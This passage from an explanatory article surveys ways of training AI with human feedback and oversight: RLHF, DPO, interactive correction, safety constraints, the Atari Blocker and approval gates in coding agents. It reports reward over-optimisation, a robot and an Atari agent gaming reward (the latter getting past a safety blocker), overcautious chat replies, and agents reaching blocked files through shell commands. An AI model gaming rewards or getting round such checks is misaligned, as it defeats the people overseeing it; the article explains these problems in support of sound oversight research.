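where β (beta) is a number that the developer chooses. The larger it is, the more a given change costs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for this KL penalty. It encourages the model to keep trying varied outputs rather than settle on a single one, and it keeps the outputs similar to those that the reward model saw in its own training.

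A short formula gives the probabilities that maximise this quantity:

new probability = old probability × exp(score / β) / Z

Z is the sum of old probability × exp(score / β) over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot can write only three notes declining a wedding invitation, with scores of 0 for note A, 1 for note B and 2 for note C.

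| | Note A | Note B | Note C | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| β = 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

The formula gives the best solution because every output ends up with the same score after its penalty is subtracted. At β = 1, note C became more likely, so its penalty of ln(0.53/0.20), or 0.97, lowers its score to 1.03. Note A became less likely, so its penalty is negative and raises its score from 0 to 1.03. Note B also ends at 1.03. If one note still scored higher, the model could raise its average score after the penalty by writing that note more often, which would increase the note's penalty until the scores were equal.

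Adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies Z and each output's weight by the same factor. It therefore doesn't matter that comparisons leave the zero point of the scores undefined. The scale of the scores does affect the probabilities, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. An output that the reference model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

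Developers have used very small values of β. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05. If training reached the optimum for that value, a one-point lead in score would multiply the odds of one output against another by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Training has a limited number of steps and may stop well short of the optimum, so its length matters as well as β. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used 0.001. The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points, enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to about 52%. They thought the penalty might have been unnecessary. Some developers adjust β automatically during training.

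### A training step

Developers can't use the formula directly because they can't calculate Z. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 of them. That allows about 10¹⁰² different answers of just 20 tokens. The training program works with a sample of answers instead. The most common method has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats these steps:

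1. The program picks a batch of prompts, and the model writes an answer to each.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. The program subtracts the penalty, which is β times the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model.
4. A further network, the value model, predicts the final result from each point in the answer. If a token leads to a better result than the value model predicted, it has a positive advantage.
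5. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

The fourth step is needed because the reward model gives one score to a whole answer, which doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. If the value model's prediction rises from 1.2 to 1.5 after a certain token, that token's credit is roughly 0.3.

PPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. Suppose the developer sets the limit at 20%, and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it. Once the probability reaches 0.12, raising it further brings no benefit until the model has written new answers. Stiennon and colleagues trained on each batch four times, so by the later passes the model was no longer the same as the one that wrote the answers. The KL penalty instead applies to the model's total distance from the reference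 model.

A PPO run needs four networks: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Newer methods drop the value model and have the model in training write several answers to the same prompt. In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the others. If three answers score 1, 2 and 6, the third has an advantage of 4.5. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the whole group's average from each score and divides the result by the spread of the group's scores. Zeng and colleagues cite an argument that sampled scores vary less in language-model training than in the problems PPO was designed for, so PPO's safeguards may be unnecessary there.

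### Learning to summarise

Stiennon and colleagues tested the approach at OpenAI on summaries of Reddit posts. Reddit users often end a long post with a summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The researchers collected 123,169 posts with such summaries and fine-tuned language models to imitate them. Raters then made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained reward models on these comparisons. They then used PPO to train models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights.

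To test the models, raters compared their summaries with the users' own. They preferred the 1.3-billion-weight model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Raters gave 7 out of 7 to 45% of the summaries from the larger of the two PPO models and to 23% of the users' summaries.

Training made the summaries longer, and longer summaries can cover more of a post. The researchers calculated that length explained about a third of the gap between PPO and imitation for the 6.7-billion-weight models. With length held constant, raters still preferred the PPO model's summaries to the users' about 65% of the time. The researchers couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether raters' time was better spent comparing summaries than writing them.

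The models could also summarise material they hadn't trained on. About two thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships, yet the 6.7-billion-weight model summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries.

In another test, the researchers took an earlier version of their reward model and varied β to see how far they could raise its score. With light training, raters liked the summaries more. With heavier training, the summaries got worse even though the reward model predicted that people would prefer them, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices. Raising the reward model's score past the point where quality starts to fall is called over-optimisation.

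### InstructGPT

OpenAI next applied the method to general requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often didn't do what a user asked. They hired about 40 contractors, screened partly for their ability to recognise sensitive content. Most of the prompts used for comparisons came from customers trying out OpenAI's models.

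| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 12,725 | A written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine answers to each prompt |
| PPO | 31,144 | Nothing beyond the prompts |

Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the second stage produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the training data, learning its peculiarities. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

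The resulting models, called InstructGPT, had 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights. Raters preferred the smallest model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. When InstructGPT and GPT-3 were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Raters who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often.

These results reflect the combined effects of demonstrations and comparisons. Comparing the largest InstructGPT with a model of the same size fine-tuned only on demonstrations is a better test of the reward model's contribution. Raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. Training InstructGPT took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used in GPT-3's original training.

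The training also reproduced the raters' priorities, including some that the researchers didn't want in the final product. Raters were told to put helpfulness first when they judged training data. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3 did. InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged because raters were told to reward humility about what the model knows.

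PPO also made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Raising β didn't fully reverse the losses, and it greatly lowered the scores the reward model gave. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the PPO stage worked better. The KL penalty limits how much the model changes overall, but it doesn't protect any particular skill.

### Why developers collect feedback in rounds

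A reward model trains on outputs from an earlier version of the model, and PPO then changes which outputs the model writes. Suppose the chatbot from the earlier example also writes a fourth note, once in a thousand times. The note is bad, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 8. Raters would rarely have seen it, so their comparisons could do little to correct the error. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the note's weight by about 3,000, and the trained model writes it 52% of the time. If raters now compare the new model's outputs, they will see the bad note often and mark it down, and the next reward model can learn from those comparisons.

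Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, were an early case of this practice with chat assistants. They worked mainly with models of 52 billion weights and collected comparisons in three groups:

| Source of the answers | Comparisons for helpfulness | Comparisons for harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several answers, usually 16, as chosen by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
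| Models trained with PPO and replaced about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

The third group took about five weeks. Each week, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models, and used these to train new chat models for the raters to talk to.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports that its reward models were reliable for typical answers but less so for very high-scoring ones, probably because the data contained few of them. In one test, the researchers split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a chat model on the scores of one reward model and checked the results with the other. The two agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The two reward models could also share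 some errors, which this test would not detect.

To test whether the rounds themselves helped, the researchers trained one chat model on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first group and another on about 15,000 from each of the three groups, keeping the total amount of data and the training settings the same. Raters clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. The researchers warn that their raters probably became more skilled during the project, which could account for some of the improvement.

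Answers from later rounds are harder to judge. The final reward model predicted raters' choices correctly 74% of the time for answers from the starting model, but only 67% for answers from the weekly models, because both options were usually good. PPO also tends to make a model's answers less varied, which leaves raters with less to compare. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by having raters talk to several versions of the model at once.

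New rounds of feedback help only if they contain the kind of answer that developers want. For the harmfulness comparisons, raters tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful of two replies, which steered each conversation towards worse behaviour. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few thoughtful responses to dangerous requests. Some early chat models suggested therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to have raters choose the best reply instead.

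### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the formula for the best probabilities and solves it for the score:

score = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + β × ln Z

Nobody can calculate Z, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt and so have the same Z, which cancels:

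P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−*d*), where *d* = β × ln(new_A / old_A) − β × ln(new_B / old_B)

This holds for the three notes. At β = 1, the logarithm is 0.97 for note C and −1.03 for note A. The difference of 2 equals C's lead in score and gives C an 88% chance of winning against A. Comparing the model's probabilities with the reference model's therefore gives the differences in score.

DPO puts this probability into the same loss that developers use for a reward model. At the start, the model and the reference model are identical, so every prediction is 50% and every loss is 0.69. Training then raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, making the largest adjustments for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

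Developers don't have to train a reward model or a value model, and the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. This saves memory and computing time.

Methods like DPO, which don't train a separate reward model, lose the ability to score new answers as the model changes. InstructGPT's PPO stage could use 31,144 prompts for which nobody had judged an answer, because the reward model supplied the scores. Basic DPO can learn only from prompts with comparisons. It also places weaker constraints on outputs that the comparisons don't cover. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three answers, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Raters have only said that the first is better than the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second answer has a probability of zero, regardless of the third answer's probability. The trained model could therefore write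 the third answer 90% of the time, even though no rater has judged it and the reference model would never write it. The KL penalty in the original objective rules this out.

Some experiments have favoured DPO and others PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion weights on the Reddit summaries. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. For dialogue, the researchers had no PPO model of their own, and they couldn't get one from elsewhere to outperform Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model with no fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues cite a later study that compared the two methods on dialogue, again with GPT-4 as judge. PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties.

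Part of the difference may come from the data rather than the loss, since PPO trains on the model's latest answers and basic DPO trains on a fixed collection. Developers can also run DPO in rounds, each using new comparisons of the current model's answers. This requires generating and judging new answers, as PPO does, but still avoids PPO's value model.

### Human preferences in current training

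In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still describe demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning as the standard sequence, with DPO as the best-known alternative. Zeng and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that developers appear to need reinforcement learning to get the most out of a language model. But for mathematics and code, developers can now often use verifiable rewards instead of scores based on people's preferences.

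The Chinese company DeepSeek used both automatic rewards and preferences to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It first trained a version called R1-Zero purely on automatic rewards, using GRPO. R1-Zero became good at solving problems but wrote poorly and sometimes mixed languages within an answer. For R1, DeepSeek kept the automatic rewards for the early training and used demonstrations and preferences in the later stages to improve the writing.

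Preferences don't have to come from people. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers used human comparisons to train the initial models for helpfulness, but replaced human judgements of harmfulness with AI feedback. So if a developer says it trained a model on preferences, readers can't tell from that alone how many of the judgements people made. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 shows that people still make some.

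## How people correct a system while it is acting

The methods described so far use judgements made after a system has finished an answer or a stretch of play. People can also teach a system while it is still acting, either by signalling approval or disapproval or by taking over the controls. What the system learns depends on how its designers interpret the signal or the takeover.

### Live approval signals

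Suppose a person teaches a robot to fetch a ball by pressing a button worth +1 whenever it does well. One option is to train the robot to maximise its total score. But if the trainer presses the button for every step towards the ball and ignores steps away from it, the robot can keep raising its score by walking back and forth. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which loops like this often led to unintended behaviour.

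Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoided the problem by designing TAMER, a system that doesn't add up signals. They reasoned that trainers have already considered where an action leads when they praise it, so each signal can stand for the action's long-run worth. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's signal for every available action and picks the action with the highest prediction. When no signal arrives, it leaves its predictions unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or left.

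Signals also arrive late. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds. In one of their tasks, a simulated car chose an action about every 0.15 seconds, so a press could refer to any of several recent actions. TAMER spread the credit over the actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press.

In Tetris, agents trained by nine people cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games to learn. *Deep TAMER* (2017) tested a later version of the method on a bowling video game. In 15 minutes, six of nine people trained an agent that could outplay them.

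Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a system improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by having people train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. In the first two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same safe but slow route. People scored each step from −50 to 50, and the first step of that route received these average scores:

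- 9.8 from people whose dog had behaved badly
- −18.3 from people whose dog had behaved passably
- −10.8 from people whose dog had behaved well

Trainers praised the same step only when it improved on what the dog was already doing. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat a trainer's signal as an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the system's current behaviour. PPO calculates the same quantity with a value model. Suppose three routes are worth 2, 6 and 10. While the dog nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about +4. Once the dog nearly always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of about −4, and the best route has almost none. A trainer who follows this pattern stops praising good behaviour once it has become routine.

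This fading praise can lead TAMER to abandon correct behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues used many quick button presses to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed still, but when they rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward. The press gave much less reward than TAMER had predicted, so the algorithm lowered its estimate for staying still until driving forward looked better.

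The COACH algorithm makes an action more likely after any positive signal and less likely after any negative one, so a weak reward that follows a strong one still reinforces the action. COACH learned five behaviours on a robot, each in under two minutes, while the TAMER algorithm learned only three. The trainer was one of the researchers who developed COACH and used techniques that suit it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how untrained people would fare.

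COACH can learn poorly from a trainer who scores actions by a fixed standard. If a mediocre action always gets +1 and the best one +4, each +1 still strengthens the mediocre action, and the system may rarely try the best one. More feedback can correct this in principle. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges with ordinary rewards as well as with advantages.

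Pressing buttons throughout a task is tiring, so some researchers have looked for signals that take no effort. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) used the electrical response people's brains produce when they notice a mistake. A program estimated the probability of this response, and a simulated robot arm received a higher reward when the probability was lower. The arm learned about as well as it did with a detailed hand-written reward. But Kim replayed brain recordings from an earlier experiment, so nobody was reacting to the arm as it learned, and the result can't show whether this signal also fades as a robot improves.

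### Why copying an expert fails

Unlike an approval signal, an expert's demonstration shows what a system should have done instead. But demonstrations cover only the situations the expert gets into. For a self-driving car, they would mostly show a car in the middle of its lane. If the system makes a small steering error and drifts towards the verge, it is in a situation the expert never demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another error.

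Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad this can get. Suppose the system disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert encounters, and a task takes *T* steps, each of which can cost at most 1. Then

extra cost of using the system ≤ *T*² × ε

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 errors. A run of 100 steps can't contain more than 100 errors, so the bound doesn't rule out failure at every step.

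Real tasks may go better than the bound, but some come close to this kind of growth. Ross and colleagues cite a task in which a system produces a sequence, using each output to work out the next. In a two-symbol version, one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake reverses it. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, their formula gives an average of 0.5 wrong outputs in 10 steps and 29 in 100 steps, more than 50 times as many.

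More recordings of the expert may not help, because they show the same well-handled situations again. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), asks the expert about the situations that the system reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the system trains on the recording.
2. The system performs the task itself.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached.
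4. The system trains again on all the answers collected so far, and the process repeats from the second step.

This is the same reasoning that leads developers of chatbots to collect comparisons in rounds. Ross and colleagues show that if the system's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, then

extra cost ≤ *u* × *T* × ε

where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With *u* = 1, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps gives a bound of 1 instead of 100. DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant that doesn't grow with the number of steps.

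The improvement depends on three conditions. First, the expert must be able to recover from the system's mistakes with little further error. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, as when a car drives off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is as bad as before. Second, the system must be able to match the expert in all the situations collected, which is harder than matching the expert only in the middle of the lane. Third, the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

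Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a person as the expert. A system that only copied the expert's laps kept falling off the track, no matter how many laps it trained on. A system trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger is awkward for human experts. In its simplest form, the program records how a driver turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. In another version, control switches at random between the driver and the system, which can feel like a delay in the steering. People rely on seeing the results of their actions, so they can steer worse in both versions.

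*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to take over. The system drives the car until the person thinks it has entered a dangerous situation. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control to the system. The program records only these recoveries and adds them to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues compared copying alone, DAgger and HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each system started with 10,000 recorded expert actions and then received up to 10,000 more. In a short test, the system trained only by copying left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger system left the road once and had one collision, while the HG-DAgger system did neither. The researchers caution that they had too little test data for these differences to be statistically reliable. HG-DAgger also learned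 faster and more steadily in simulation.

Developers can also learn from when a person takes over. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks to drive and measured how much their outputs differed. They used the average disagreement at the later takeovers as a warning threshold. In simulation, the finished system had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold as in situations where it was below.

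### When the person takes over late

Kelly and colleagues note that their method isn't suitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly. A late reaction also changes what the system learns. If a robot veers off its path and the expert grabs the controls just before it hits a tree, the robot learns from the recording to avoid trees, but it may not learn to stay on the path. Experts may also react later as a system improves, because they trust it to recover by itself.

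Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model an inattentive expert with a threshold, α. The expert mentally adds up the system's errors over the last few seconds and takes over when the total exceeds α. An attentive expert has a low threshold and a distracted one a high threshold. People can't state such a number precisely, so after each takeover they choose one of four levels:

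1. The system had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious mistake and would have crashed within 10 steps.
3. It was about to crash.
4. It had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to prevent a crash.

These levels let a program compare stretches of driving. If a distracted expert took over after one stretch and an attentive expert let another pass, the first stretch must have been worse. If the attentive expert took over and the distracted one didn't, the program can't tell which stretch was worse. Zhu and colleagues put the valid comparisons into the Bradley–Terry formula to train a cost function, which works like a reward model for bad driving. They also add random errors to the expert's actions and train the function to give larger errors a higher cost. The driving system then learns to imitate the expert where the expert was in control and to keep its predicted cost low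 everywhere, including the moments before a takeover.

People supervised three simulated driving tasks. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Task | Result | HG-DAgger | Zhu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Distance travelled, in simulator units | 510 | 928 |
| | Runs that ended early | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | Runs completed | 61% | 72% |
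| | Runs that ended early | 36% | 24% |
| Junction | Runs completed | 52% | 51% |
| | Runs that ended early | 45% | 40% |

The new method also used extra training runs with no supervisor. A system trained without those runs still travelled 833 units on the motorway, and 50% of its runs ended early. Rougher labels for the expert's attention reduced the distance to 706. The motorway task had over 2,200 takeovers, more than any other task, which may partly explain the large gain there.

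In a separate test on a simulated humanoid, a program acted as the expert, so the researchers could control exactly how late it took over. With the same amount of expert data, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 after prompt takeovers and 3,343 after late ones. The new method scored 3,863 with late takeovers, recovering part of the loss.

### Corrections on real robots

A system that learns only by imitation rarely outperforms its teacher, so recent robot systems combine corrections with reinforcement learning. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. The robot then practises while an operator watches and can take over with a 3D mouse. A separate program uses camera images to detect when the task is complete and gives a reward. The operator intervenes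 often at first and less as the robot improves.

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation trained on the same amount of human data:

| Task | Hours of supervised training | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard part | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% |
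| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL was also faster, inserting the memory card in 4.8 seconds rather than 8.3. Corrections were not the only reason for the gains. Correcting the robot was impractical while it learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, so it trained on 30 demonstrations and its own practice. It still succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 8% for imitation. If the operator keeps steering the robot all the way to success, the algorithm can overestimate the value of the situations that came before, which makes training unstable. Luo and colleagues recommend making specific corrections and letting the robot explore in between.

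The company Physical Intelligence used corrections to improve a general-purpose robot model that it had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robot attempts a task, an operator sometimes takes over to correct it, and people record whether it succeeded. A second network learns to predict, at each moment, how much longer the task will take. The training program uses these predictions to label each action as better or worse than a set standard, and the robot model trains on all the actions with their labels. When the robot is put to work, the model is given the label for better actions, "positive", and produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

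This training more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

The program labels every human correction as positive, which assumes that the operator always acts well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption isn't quite true. Taking over disrupts the task, the quality of corrections varies, and an operator can't easily improve subtle things such as overall speed. They found that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and that the robot needs its own practice for the rest.

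Researchers were still building on both systems in 2026. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapted Physical Intelligence's method to humanoid robots for shops, and *ReF-HIL* (2026) used HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger for comparison on five tasks with a real robot arm. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticised this line of work for making robots learn each task as a whole instead of in stages, and for not explicitly preparing them for changes in what their cameras see.

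## How people set limits on what a system does

Corrections during a task mostly teach a system to do that task better. People also need to rule some actions out, however well they might score. To do this, they train the model on judgements of harm, block dangerous actions one at a time, make the system ask before it acts, or stop it. The KL penalty can't rule actions out, because it limits how far training moves a model whether or not the change is harmful.

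### Limits learned from judgements of harm

If raters give only one overall preference, each of them has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters to judge the two separately. In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. Raters could mark a complete, well-organised answer as more helpful and a refusal that mentions the legal consequences as less harmful.

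Raters first marked each answer safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Raters agreed with each other on 69% of the helpfulness judgements and 67% of the safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

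The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a second model, the cost model, on the harm comparisons. A limit has to be a fixed number, but comparisons alone don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale, so the researchers used the safe and unsafe labels to set it. Training treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Harmful answers therefore tend to get positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a cost of −3 means about a 5% chance that a rater would call the answer unsafe.

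Training then aims for the highest average helpfulness score that keeps the average cost within a limit. The program subtracts λ (lambda) times the cost from the helpfulness score, and it adjusts this penalty weight as training goes on:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

The number α (alpha) sets how fast λ changes. In the last round of training, Dai and colleagues started with λ = 1, α = 0.04 and a limit of −3. Suppose the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit. The logarithm of λ rises by 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, so λ goes from 1 to 1.08. With an average cost of −5, λ would fall to 0.92, and training would put more weight on helpfulness. If the cost stays above the limit, λ rises faster at each step, because the old λ multiplies each change. After ten steps at an average cost of −1, λ would be about 4.

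The researchers applied this method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still led to harmful answers and added them to the training set. On the test prompts, the share of answers that raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In comparisons by human judges, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to beating the original model about 89% and 80% of the time.

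Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than the adjustable weight, as judged by GPT-4.

The limit applies only to the average. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to stay within it, but found this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning. Nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 6 average exactly −3, so they meet the limit even though one of them is clearly harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that even the average stays within the limit, and builds on the method to provide a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*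 (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is writing, without changing its weights.

### Blocking actions before they happen

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, an ordinary reinforcement learning system learns to avoid an action only after trying it, or something similar, and receiving a bad result. A chatbot in training can write a harmful answer without hurting anyone, but a self-driving car can't safely learn to avoid pedestrians by hitting them.

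Their solution was to put a person between the system and its surroundings. They tested it on Atari games, in three stages:

1. For 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a classifier, which they called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block an action even on weak suspicion, since a missed catastrophe was worse than a false alarm.
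3. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game at full speed. It never stopped checking the agent's actions.

Two of the researchers watched the games. For each game, they defined a catastrophe that a person could prevent at the last moment without being good at the game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
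| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Without any oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

In Road Runner, the agent could raise its score by getting past the Blocker and dying at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its enemy, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker probably failed because this position looked unlike its training examples. The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had trained it on, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and trained it again. Deaths fell by a factor of 20 but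 didn't stop. The agent found the Blocker's mistakes through random exploration, and the game rewarded it for each one, but it had no plan to deceive the Blocker.

Saunders and colleagues also tried a large penalty without any blocking. The agents had far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but the rate never fell to zero. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Once the agent had learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, it had no recent bad experiences there to learn from, and the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent that had stopped learning and always took its most probable action attempted no catastrophes. A system that keeps learning may therefore need a block as well as a penalty.

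The Blocker could be reused with agents of other designs. In Pong, it stopped every catastrophe, even when the researchers had trained the agent to seek out catastrophes.

The main obstacle is human time, which the researchers estimate with a simple formula:

human time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong, a person had to watch for about 4.4 hours, spending 0.8 seconds on each observation to collect 120 examples of catastrophic actions. It took so little time because an untrained agent tried something catastrophic once every 166 observations. An agent that had already learned to be careful might do so once in 100,000, and collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent can fall off ledges in many different rooms, the researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for at least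 a year. They suggested calling the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar situation, which requires a program that never overlooks a new kind of danger.

### Approval gates for AI agents

AI agents now write code, run commands and edit files on people's computers. They work too fast for a user to watch every step, so developers usually program them to stop and ask for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was set to request approval before running a command or changing a file.

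The gate is part of the harness, the program that carries out the model's requests. When the model proposes an action, the harness checks it against a set of rules, then runs it, blocks it, or prompts the user and waits for a decision. The user can approve the action once, reject it, or turn off prompts for similar actions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the gates in six coding agents. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask before their built-in tools change a file in the user's project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor don't. These rules have a large gap because they don't apply to ordinary shell commands, which an agent can often use to read a file that the harness blocks its built-in tools from reading. Harnesses therefore also check the text of commands, but many different commands can delete the same file.

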